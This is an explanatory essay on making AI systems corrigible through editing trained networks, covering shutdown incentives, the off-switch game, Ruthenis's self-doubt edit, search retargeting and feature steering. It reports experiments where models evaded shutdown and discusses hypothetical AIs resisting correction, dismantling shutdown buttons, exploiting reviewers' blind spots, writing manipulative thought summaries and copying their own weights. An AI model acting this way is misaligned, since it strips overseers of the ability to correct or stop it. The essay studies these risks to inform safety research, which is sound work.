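# Editing an AI's uncertainty and reasoning after training to make it corrigible: the tools required and the tools that exist

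## What is corrigibility, and what is there inside a trained network to edit?

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to AI research and set four requirements for such a system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should repair it or at least report the fault. It should preserve people's ability to correct it through every later change, and any new system it builds should be corrigible too.

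Most proposals try to secure these properties through the goals or training an AI receives. In a 2022 post, Thane Ruthenis suggested another approach, model surgery, which makes direct, targeted changes to the weights or internal structure of a model that has already learned to reason. Whether surgery could work depends partly on what makes an AI resist correction and partly on what a trained network contains.

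### Why an AI might resist correction

Suppose an AI maximises some utility function U, a formula that scores outcomes, and its makers then realise that they should have given it a different function, U\*. In most cases the future scores higher on U if the AI keeps maximising U, so the AI has an incentive to prevent the switch or to hide the need for one. Soares and colleagues point out that this incentive remains even if the AI fully understands that its makers intended U\*, because it still evaluates the switch using U.

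The strength of this argument is in dispute. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an AI may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying switched on need not serve them as a whole. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the broadest test he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in the three models it tested once the instructions spelled out how to shut down. Some models therefore do sometimes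 resist shutdown, at least partly because of unclear instructions. These tests don't settle the argument from goals, which is about more capable systems.

An obvious fix is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that, in their model, too low a reward leaves the AI with a reason to prevent the press, while too high a reward gives it a reason to provoke the press, if necessary by doing something alarming. A reward that exactly matches what the AI would otherwise have earned removes both incentives, but a small additional incentive can upset this balance. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that, in a simple version of this scheme, the AI dismantles the button if it can put the hardware to even slightly profitable use.

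### Uncertainty as a remedy, and how it runs out

Uncertainty looks more promising, because it gives the AI a reason of its own to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot whose aim is to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Write U_a for what the plan is worth to the human, and count being off as 0. If the human always decides correctly, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

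Δ = min{ E[U_a | U_a > 0] · Pr(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · Pr(U_a < 0) }.

For a robot that leans towards acting, the second term is smaller. It is the harm that the human's veto would avert, weighted by the probability of that harm. The gain is positive as long as the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, and it shrinks to zero as the robot's uncertainty does.

An AI that is unsure of its goal has an incentive to ask people, but only until it becomes confident enough. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to goal A and 0.4 to goal B. Serving the right goal scores 10, serving the wrong one scores 0, and asking people subtracts 1. If the AI asks, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. If it acts on its best guess, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it asks. Once further evidence raises its confidence in A to 0.95, acting has an expected score of 9.5, and the AI stops asking. The switch happens at a confidence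 of 0.9. Reducing the penalty for asking to 0.1 only raises that threshold to 0.99.

If A is the right goal, no harm follows. But if people want C, to which the AI assigns zero probability, it will treat their protests as evidence about A and B. In a deliberately crude example from Soares and colleagues, an AI must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what that involves. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

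This is the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital is an online encyclopedia where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, set out much of his thinking. Its entry *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that the trouble can start long before the AI has finished learning. The AI can also avoid shutdown, gather the evidence for itself and then act on what it has learned. In the numbers above, if watching people would reveal the right goal but reduce the payoff by 0.5, the AI expects 9.5 from doing this, even while its confidence in A is only 0.6. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist correction before it knows which goal is right.

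Carey analyses a case where a programming error puts a wrong sign in the AI's formula for human reward in 10 per cent of games. In half of those games, the AI calculates a reward of 54 for a plan that is worth -50 to the human, so it ignores the order to shut down. These disasters, which occur in 5 per cent of all games, lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the best outcome (a gain of 2) can offset. Hard-wiring the AI to obey the shutdown order brings the average back up to 0.9, until the AI finds a path that avoids the place where the button works.

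Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, thinks the objection is mistaken. In an exchange with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he answers that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if someone had given it a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that ruled out the right goal. Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops inquiring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. The blog's author doesn't take a side, and sees the central question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nothing can correct. That possibility is hard to rule out for a trained network, because nobody writes down its starting probabilities, so nobody can check what they leave out. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result also assumes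 an AI that is already trying to serve a human's utility, and that building such an AI is an open problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether deference requires uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that it does, along with other conditions. *The Oversight Game* (2025), however, cites a framework by Aran Nayebi that meets criteria for corrigibility with no uncertainty about preferences, by ranking several utilities in strict order of priority.

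Yudkowsky wants a different kind of doubt. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as unfinished work that they are still trying to get right and whose design may be faulty. When it calculates that some drastic action would be hugely valuable, it checks with people first, and it also doubts its calculation of what they would say. An agent with only ordinary uncertainty about its goals averages over the possibilities, takes the best action, and never doubts the formula by which it learns from people. Nobody has a formal account of the kind of doubt Yudkowsky wants. The difficulty, according to Arbital, is explaining why the agent would still expect its own reasoning to be bad after taking all the evidence into account, including the sight of people walking towards the off switch. Ruthenis had in mind an edit to a model's trust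 in its own reasoning, and such an edit would have to produce a state that resolves this difficulty.

### What there is to edit

In a hand-written program, a programmer could look for the line that computes confidence. Modern AI systems are instead trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs. Astral Codex Ten notes that this procedure offers no natural way to include an instruction such as "be uncertain about your goal". Any goals, doubts or habits of thought a network has are spread across those numbers.

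The numbers are of two kinds. Weights are what training sets, often many billions of them, and they stay the same from one use of the model to the next. Activations are the values that the network computes afresh for each input. A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing things inside language models, write the step from layer l to the next as

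x^(l+1) = x^l + attention(x^l) + feed-forward(x^l + attention(x^l)),

leaving out some rescaling. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and its individual units are the network's neurons. Since layers only ever add to the stream, researchers can take the final output apart and ask how much each component contributed.

A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French" or "the subject is plural". It often corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations. A token's activations at one layer, say 4,000 numbers, mark a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and the further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Networks rarely have one neuron per feature. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions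 at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so a network can learn to represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. It causes a little interference between features, and it means that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features, so changing the neuron to weaken one feature also alters others.

Researchers have two main tools for reading features. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property that people have labelled. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels and is typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the activations it reads. It is trained to reconstruct those activations while keeping only a few of its own units active at once.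 Researchers hope that each unit then stands for one feature, but the reconstruction is never perfect and some units never activate.

Reading a network's activations can't show what a feature does, so researchers also intervene on them. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the standard demonstration, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters scramble the words "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations make "Seattle" likely again.

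Steering also alters activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector along a feature's direction, so that the model behaves as if the feature were stronger or weaker. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector. A weight edit is the only one of these tools that leaves a lasting change in the model. It changes selected weights without general retraining, often by adding a small correction to one layer's matrix.

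### When a feature counts as located

Reports that somebody has "found" a feature can rest on very different evidence. Three tests separate the cases.

The weakest test of a feature is whether the activations can be used to predict, on new examples, if the property is present. A good probe can pass this test while reading something the model never uses. *Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes measuring this gap by subtracting the effect of an intervention from the probe's accuracy, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A result near 1 means that the probe detects the property reliably but intervening on it has almost no effect on what the model does. The probe may also have learned a spurious correlation in the dataset, which is how *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) interprets high probe accuracy when steering has little effect.

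The second test is whether the feature causes the behaviour, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does in the expected direction. Many candidates fail this test. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) used a consistency score to pick out sparse-autoencoder features that set a model translating, and concluded that features with higher scores have larger causal effects. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) then checked 22 features in each of two Gemma models (Google's open-weight family), all of which had passed such a filter in all four settings. In each model, only one feature behaved as expected, and the other 21 had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction.

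Establishing what a feature means requires causal evidence of both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that a plural subject activates a plural feature, which in turn promotes plural verbs. By the same standard, a "doubt" feature would have to become more active when the model has grounds for doubt, and that increase would have to make the model more cautious. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which patched one token position and one layer at a time, warns that when a patch has no effect, the signal may be at other positions or spread over several components. It also warns that a sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that the network has.

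Last, the feature should be specific. If a network is fragile enough, disturbing almost any part of it will change the behaviour under study, so *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) compares the chosen components with random sets of the same size before making any claim of localisation. The intervention should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. If steering makes a model hesitate as much over simple arithmetic as over a risky plan, it has changed something much broader than the model's trust in its plans.

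## What would the proposed edit change, and when would it be made?

In *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* (2022), Ruthenis treats Arbital's description of a self-doubting agent as a literal design specification. The edited AI would repeatedly receive summaries of its own thinking. It would start out believing that this thinking is probably bad, and only people could give it evidence to the contrary, through a channel fixed in advance.

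The AI would doubt its plans for outside tasks, but Ruthenis wants it to be just as unsure about how it reduces its uncertainty, describes its thoughts to people and responds to their answers. An AI that is unsure only of its goal can still evade its makers with complete confidence. Under his proposal, if the AI came up with a plan to seize the feedback channel, it would regard that plan too as probably bad reasoning and have to submit it for approval before acting. He hopes this would avoid the problem of fully updated deference.

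### What the edit takes for granted

Ruthenis sees no way to produce this kind of doubt through ordinary training, so he assumes researchers have fairly advanced tools for reading and altering networks. He also makes some large assumptions about the AI.

Most of the proposal depends on the idea that general intelligence comes from a general-purpose search, a single mechanism that takes a description of any problem and returns a plan for solving it. It finds the plan by searching the AI's world-model, the AI's internal picture of how things work. The same search would produce a plan for cutting a hospital's electricity bill and a plan for explaining those cuts to the hospital's manager. Ruthenis takes this idea from an earlier post and doesn't argue for it.

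He also assumes that the AI already monitors itself. Some structure around the search would record how the search arrived at a plan, compress that record into a thought summary and feed the summary back to the search. He expects such a structure because it would help almost any planner to plan better, and he points out that people have one. If an AI lacked one, someone would have to grow it or build it by hand, which he calls a major complication.

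The AI should also be roughly as capable as a person. That assumption determines when the edit can happen.

### The wrapper and its four jobs

Once researchers have found the search, they would wrap it in ordinary hand-written code. The wrapper has to obtain the thought summary, have the reasoning in it judged, request feedback if the reasoning is judged poor, and use the feedback to change how the AI reasons.

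Suppose the search proposes to save electricity by shutting off the ventilation in unused wards at night. The wrapper collects the thought summary, which might show that the search counted a ward as unused if no patient was booked into it. The AI then estimates the probability that this reasoning is valid. If the estimate is too low, the AI has to ask people about the plan, ideally with the summary translated into words they can follow. It could do this through a simple text file where it writes questions and reads replies. Suppose someone replies that night staff sleep in some of those wards. The AI should then drop the plan and change its reasoning policy so that it finds out who uses a room before treating it as empty.

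That last step is the least developed. Ruthenis suggests that the AI might change how it turns commands into problem descriptions, so that it translates "cut the bill" into something closer to "cut the bill without making anyone worse off" before it searches. It might instead change its world-model by adding a concept or adjusting an existing one, such as "unused". He expects the options to depend on how the particular AI works. If it has some kind of scratchpad, it might write the correction there.

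The wrapper can be simple because Ruthenis would have it pass the hard questions back to the search. These include "how aligned is this thought process?", how to ask people, and how to use their answers. The search would then be judging its own reasoning, which is the reasoning in doubt. This looks circular, but less so if the search solves whatever problem it receives and the AI's goals enter only through the problem description. If a network's goals and planning aren't separate, the AI would be judging its plans by the same goals that people are worried about.

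### An illustration of the validity prior

Ruthenis would add the doubt to the world-model as a new feature. Its starting value is the validity prior, the probability the AI assigns to its own reasoning being sound before it has any human feedback. He wants this to be low for every kind of reasoning, but he gives no number and no rule for updating it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

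A common way to update a probability from experience is the Beta distribution, which keeps two running totals, a for successes and b for failures, and estimates the probability of success as a/(a + b). Start the AI at Beta(1, 19), as if it had seen one sound piece of reasoning and nineteen unsound ones. The validity prior is then 1/20, or 0.05. Each time people approve a piece of reasoning, add s to the successes, where s is a number from 0 to 1 for how similar that reasoning is to the reasoning now in question. After n approvals and no rejections,

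validity = (1 + s·n) / (20 + s·n).

Ten approvals of identical reasoning (s = 1) raise the estimate to 11/30, or 0.37. Ten approvals of reasoning with a similarity of 0.2 count as two and raise the estimate to 3/22, or 0.14. If the AI may act without asking once the estimate reaches 0.9, it needs 170 approvals of identical reasoning, or 850 at a similarity of 0.2.

| Similarity (s) | After 10 approvals | After 170 approvals | After 17,000 approvals |
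|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The estimate depends mostly on how the AI measures similarity. Suppose people have approved 170 plans for copying files to a backup server, and the AI now plans to copy its own weights to a server outside the company. A measure that compares only the steps, which are nearly the same, might give a similarity of 0.9. That puts the estimate at 0.89, just short of the point where the AI stops asking. A measure that also considers what the AI is copying, and why, might give a similarity of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.12.

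Ruthenis requires feedback to make the AI more confident only about reasoning similar to what people have reviewed. The bottom rows of the table show that even at a similarity of 0.01, enough approvals raise the estimate to 0.9. The AI stays cautious about unfamiliar reasoning only if the similarity is exactly zero, so someone has to set a similarity threshold below which approvals don't count. Ruthenis leaves much of this to the AI, which would propose ways to classify its own thoughts for people to accept or reject.

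The illustration also makes one problem look easier than it is, because in its formula only human approval can make the AI more confident. A real reasoner would have plenty of other evidence about its own reliability, such as a thousand problems it had solved correctly. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum essay, compares the difficulty to that of someone who follows moral rules instead of working out the best action each time. Anyone who fully trusts their own judgement would do better to drop the rules, so a person who keeps following them must never become confident in certain parts of their reasoning, while routinely becoming confident about other things. The essay grants that a prior which never updates on chosen beliefs is easy to construct in a toy case, but considers it an impressive achievement to put one into a realistic general-purpose reasoner.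 Ruthenis's proposal is more delicate still, because it requires a doubt that people can remove but other evidence can't.

A long record of feedback creates another risk, because an AI could use thousands of past approvals and refusals to learn its reviewers' blind spots. The same essay gives the example of a person who behaves well by imagining what a mentor would say. If they know the mentor's blind spots, they can avoid anything the mentor would notice and still do things the mentor would reject on reflection.

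### The endless request for feedback

With such a low validity prior, the AI can't get started. It doubts its plan for the hospital, so it plans to ask for feedback. That plan also comes from its own reasoning, so it doubts that too and plans to ask people how it should ask. This new plan also needs approval, and so on without end.

Ruthenis mainly suggests that people break the loop by hand. They would translate the AI's first few thought summaries themselves and work out whether its plan for asking is a trick, a blunder or a sensible plan. Then they would let it ask, however clumsily, and answer. The AI would then get stuck again, because it needs a plan for learning from the answer and still has no approved way to ask about that plan. People would have to translate and criticise this plan too, and repeat this until the AI proposed a good way of learning from feedback, which they would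 force through. The AI could then learn to explain itself better, and after that to solve ordinary problems better. It would ask less often as each kind of reasoning became familiar.

Since people need these translations only at the beginning, the method can be slow and awkward. Ruthenis also expects thought summaries to be easier to read than raw activations, because the AI has already compressed them into a form that its deliberate reasoning can use. That gives some reason for hope, but people may still be unable to understand a format that suits one part of a network. Mistakes in these early translations would also do the most harm, since people rely on the translations to choose the policy by which the AI learns from all later feedback.

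Ruthenis's alternative is to hard-code the request for feedback. Researchers would give the search a fixed problem: produce an honest and understandable translation of the AI's thoughts for humans. The AI's way of asking would then need no approval, so the loop would never begin. People would no longer have to translate the AI's thoughts by hand, but they would have to express "honest" and "understandable" in the AI's own concepts, which requires a much fuller understanding of its world-model. The proposal also assumes that they can give the search a new target. Ruthenis thinks this target may be easier to specify than human values or obedience to the spirit of a command. He hopes that research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, will help.

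Neither solution satisfied him. He named the loop as one of two significant issues with the design, along with the question of who should be on the other end of the channel. He suspected that a single change might solve both, but couldn't find one.

The protection also has a gap, because the wrapper examines a thought process only after it has finished. An AI that knew about the arrangement could, while still planning, write a thought summary that manipulates its reader. Ruthenis hopes that a human-level AI will be incapable of this, and argues that by the time it becomes capable it should no longer want to. He would add "paranoid precautions" but doesn't describe any.

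### Why the timing matters, and whether there is a right time

Because the defence relies on the AI's limits, the edit has to be made before the AI is far more capable than people. Ruthenis expects an AI that capable to hack its way around the edit. The edit also has to wait until the model is generally intelligent, because before then it would lack the features he wants to change. He compares editing too early to a type error, which programmers get when they apply an operation to the wrong kind of object.

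The developers would therefore have to train a model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), recognise that they had done so, and stop. Even then, a less capable AI might be unable to devise good policies for learning from feedback or explaining its thoughts, while a more capable one would be harder to contain. The developers might also have to stop training the whole network after the edit, since Ruthenis thinks more gradient descent could break it.

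The claim that the necessary features form late is hard to test. One relevant feature is a unified world-model, in which a change made in one place takes effect everywhere. In a follow-up, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Ruthenis discusses ROME, a method that rewrites single facts inside language models. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model describes the tower as being there but doesn't mention it when the conversation is about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also don't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. A validity prior that behaved this way would be useless, because the AI might call its reasoning unreliable when asked but never apply that belief to the plan it was about to carry out.

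Ruthenis considers three explanations for these results. The models may have a unified world-model that researchers have failed to see. They may be too weak to need one, in which case it might form only along with general-purpose search. The third possibility is that training never favours one. He is fairly sure that the truth is a mixture of the first two. He argues that a unified world-model becomes useful once tasks affect one another. An AI that plays chess and separately argues with people can keep two unconnected models. If it argues with its opponent during a game, it needs to connect the two models, because a heated exchange may explain a careless move. It could even start an argument on purpose to win, which requires a planner with access to everything the AI knows.

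That argument addresses when a unified world-model would be useful, not when, or whether, training produces one. The ROME results fit all three explanations, and they concern models from before 2023. The lower limit on timing is therefore a reasonable guess with little direct evidence. A planner, a record of its reasoning and a unified world-model also don't have to appear at the same time.

If the edit has to happen when a model reaches general intelligence, people also need to agree on when that is. *AGI is Here* (2026), a forum post from February, says it had just happened, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The post applies the standards its author would have used in 2018, including the ability to reason in new ways, plan and achieve goals. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, makes the more qualified claim that AI has reached expert level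 on many cognitive tasks, though unevenly, and judges AI by what it does rather than what it "is".

Ruthenis has taken the opposite view, at least of the models available up to 2025. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he expected that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. That September, in a comment on Zvi's post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". He still gave large language models about a 20 per cent chance of leading to a transformative technology or to catastrophe.

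Claims that AGI has arrived are mostly about performance, so they are of limited help in planning the edit. Duraisamy deliberately sets aside a system's internal workings, which the edit depends on. A model might pass every test of general ability by using many specialised skills, with no central planner for researchers to find. Some of a system's ability may also come from software outside the network, which changes to the weights would not affect.

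Uneven ability causes a deeper problem for the timing. Ruthenis describes a single scale on which an AI passes the human level and only later becomes dangerous to edit. But AI companies don't advance all abilities together. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the industry set out to find general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research. An AI would need those skills to understand a change to its own weights and undo it. A model could therefore become able to defeat the edit before it had the unified planner that the edit requires, leaving no right time to make the edit.

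### Objections, and a change of direction

Ruthenis tentatively called his proposal a significant simplification of the alignment problem. One commenter asked how it could be, given that it has difficulties other approaches to alignment generally don't. The developers would need to know that they were approaching AGI before the model went far beyond it. They would need "basically perfect interpretability", meaning an almost complete understanding of the network's internals. They would also need to get both the first translation and the measure of similarity right, and an error in either would carry risks.

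Ruthenis replied that the real disagreement was over whether the other approaches would work. He thinks any solution has to aim an AI at people very precisely, whether that means translating its thoughts honestly, caring about people or taking commands as people intend them. He considers training signals and general penalties on complexity too crude for that. He asked which promising approaches could work without such advanced interpretability, and conceded that the need for a similarity measure was a difficulty specific to his own approach. He didn't address the points about timing and translation in that reply.

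The concession is serious because other parts of his defence depend on the same measure. For example, he considers whether the AI's explanations might begin to mislead people as its thoughts became more complex. He answers that an alien kind of thought would make the AI less confident in its translation, so it would ask people how to translate it. This works only if the thought counts as alien by the AI's measure of similarity. If the measure fails, the AI keeps using a translation method that people approved for simpler thoughts, without alerting anyone.

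He is more convincing on whether people could judge an AI's reasoning policies. Their judgement only needs to be good enough for an AI at its current, roughly human level, and that AI would then help to align itself as it improved. A good policy may also be easier to recognise than to invent.

Another commenter disliked the phase of total doubt and would have traded more of the AI's corrigibility for better "friendliness". They preferred an AI that uses its whole model to reason about itself, rather than one in which people have redirected some pieces to examine others, because less of its thinking would be in doubt at any one time. They admitted that this might really be an objection to redirecting the search. Ruthenis had asked for specifics, but the exchange ended there.

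In his 2023 follow-up, Ruthenis moves away from the proposal and asks for much less, namely tools that can read and edit an AI's world-model while its plans and values remain opaque. Researchers could use these tools to point the AI at a better target, or they could keep only the world-model and train a new decision-maker on top of it. The follow-up keeps the 2022 design as a "rough sketch" of one possible use. It also supports the earlier plan in some respects. Ruthenis expects an advanced AI to need built-in functions for adding and changing concepts, which researchers could also use to write in a validity prior.

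In other respects it undermines the plan. He now gives fewer reasons to expect an AI's plans to have a consistent format, and warns that any such format may be far harder to decode than the world-model's and may differ between people and AIs, or from one AI to another. This weakens the case for translating thought summaries by hand. He also thinks that an AI with extensive knowledge of its own mind would greatly help researchers, because its world-model would serve as a manual for the rest of it. But he thinks an AI that advanced is probably not safe to interpret. The 2022 edit needs an AI that monitors its own reasoning, so the AI would need useful self-knowledge without having so much that it is dangerous.

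By September 2025 Ruthenis had stopped trying to align a complete AGI because, according to his *Research Agenda* (2025), too much of the research has to happen in sequence, too few people can do it, and time is short. He proposes instead to build a powerful world-model with no agent attached, written from the start in a symbolic language that people can learn to read. Such a model might supply the knowledge to solve the original problem, including methods for fully understanding neural networks. He published 19 other posts between December 2023 and September 2025, and none of their titles mentions corrigibility. He hasn't withdrawn the 2022 proposal, but he no longer seems to be developing it.

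### The tools required

Ruthenis ends his 2022 post with a list of challenges that call for five kinds of tool. The edit would also need a sixth kind that he doesn't list.

1. **Find the planner.** Researchers must locate the machinery that turns problems into plans, and understand it well enough to give it problems of their own.
2. **Find or create self-doubt.** The AI needs an internal state that represents "this reasoning may be unsound", responds to the reasoning at hand and makes the AI hold back.
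3. **Change reasoning policies.** Feedback must alter how the AI reasons in future, including when it stops to ask. The change must carry over to similar reasoning and to nothing else.
4. **Translate thoughts.** People need an accurate account of the AI's first thought summaries before they have any grounds to trust its own explanations.
5. **Write a belief.** Researchers must add the validity prior and a description of the feedback arrangement to the world-model, in such a way that the AI applies them to every plan it makes.
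6. **Verify the result.** Somebody must check that the doubt is really there, that only human feedback removes it and that the AI's other abilities still work.

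## Can a network's planner be found and given a different goal?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth based a proposal on the first of these tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he suggests that anyone who could read a network well enough should "just retarget the search". They would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as corrigibility or the user's intentions, then find the process that searches for plans and rewire it to use that concept as its goal. Ruthenis would instead have the search evaluate the AI's own reasoning.

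If retargeting worked, it would remove one of the main worries about trained AI, that it ends up with a goal other than the one its training was meant to produce. People would still have to choose the target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be fatal. Unlike Ruthenis, he expects researchers to retarget the AI repeatedly during training, even while the search is only partly formed, rather than wait and risk the AI becoming misaligned first.

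The plan assumes that AIs will form concepts that people can recognise, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions. It also assumes that a trained network contains a general-purpose search.

### Why a network might contain a general-purpose search

Wentworth defends the second assumption in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning a drive from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A search that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve such subproblems. One general search also takes fewer parameters (weights) than a separate method for every task. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary without breaking it, so training is more likely to find it. This argument applies only if the training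 tasks are varied enough to make a general method useful.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave two reasons for preferring more complicated schemes. He doubted that the systems people should worry about would contain a retargetable search, and he thought the plan would be useless with partial tools. If two AIs debate in front of a human judge, even a crude reading of neurons might let one show that the other is thinking about making pathogens, but it doesn't help someone who has to locate a search and rewire it. Wentworth agreed that the choice depends on these two points. His post had already argued that an AI without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous, but that is a guess about what dangerous intelligence requires.

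The two then argued about efficiency. A model that can perform 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. Shah thought it might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work would be in proposing them, and changing the rule for choosing among them might not achieve much. Wentworth replied that search needn't mean generating whole plans and testing each one. A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance, to decide which routes to explore.

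Shah answered that good heuristics are tailored to a goal, so whoever changes the goal has to change the heuristics too. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a planner can produce a heuristic by temporarily ignoring some constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful estimate of the real distance for any start and destination. On this view, most heuristics depend on the environment and survive a change of goal.

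Another commenter offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines search with specialised shortcuts for judging who is winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts and its table of solved endgames would be useless, and finding equally good replacements would probably take a new round of learning. Someone replied that systems this specialised wouldn't be AGIs, which matter most. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because people are general reasoners and are still far better at pursuing some goals than others.

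Shah also asked where the goal would be. If the whole system is a search with one fixed goal, training would probably fill it with shortcuts for that goal. If the search is a subroutine, some other part of the system must decide which problems to give it, and that is the part that needs aligning. Wentworth had the subroutine in mind. He would let the search set its own subproblems and replace only the goal of the "outermost call", which starts the whole process. Shah thought this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

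Wentworth and Shah disagreed for similar reasons about whether a person could be given a different goal. Wentworth thought that perfect tools would make this possible in an adult, and gave the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad and moderating online debates. Shah expected that it wouldn't be easy. Wentworth conceded that people spend most of their time acting on stored habits. His example shows that a person can take on new goals, but not that the brain keeps the current goal in one place where somebody could replace it. Similarly, a language model can take on a new task with every prompt, but this doesn't show that it keeps its goal in one place.

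A more basic difficulty is that researchers may fail to recognise a planner even when looking at one. *Searching for Search*, an essay on what to look for inside networks, argues that researchers don't know what "search" is beyond the usual textbook examples.

### Changing what the AI values

Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, has proposed a different edit for an AI in which one part produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value. The AI carries out the plans it values most. Researchers would find the activations that stand for a concept such as "human flourishing" and set the value of that concept very high. Byrnes compares this to a person who hears their idol rave about the moon and afterwards values everything connected with it, from moon-themed trading cards to a job as an astronaut.

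Wentworth would change the goal that the search receives, whereas Byrnes would change how the AI scores its ideas. Byrnes's plan therefore doesn't need a search that takes its goal as a separate input, but it does need a separate part that assigns value. It also has a timing problem much like Ruthenis's, because the edit has to come after the AI has learned the concept and before the AI can undermine the plan.

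Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and sees many ways for it to fail. One is that researchers could choose the wrong concept. They might play videos to the AI and record which activations appear when somebody says "human flourishing". They could easily end up with the AI's concept of a person saying those words in a video, so they would have to check when else the activations appear and what they connect to. Even if they find the right concept, its parts may come into conflict as the AI learns more. For example, an AI devoted to *human* flourishing might try to stop people from changing themselves into something not quite human.

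Corrigibility is even harder to pick out. The relevant concept is something like "I am being corrigible", and without very good interpretability, the only way to find it is to record the AI's activations while it is being sincerely corrigible. But an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way, so researchers can't check whether it is sincere. Ruthenis's validity prior is also about the AI itself, but it is easier to pick out because researchers can often check whether the AI's reasoning about a maths problem was sound.

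### A goal that researchers could move

The most direct attempt to move a goal inside a network is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied an agent with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Using only three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. They concluded that the agent has at least two goals and that the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues.

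About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 × 16 numbers. The researchers found eleven channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. In one of these, they set a single number, out of 32,768 in the whole layer, to 5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched that number's position in the grid.

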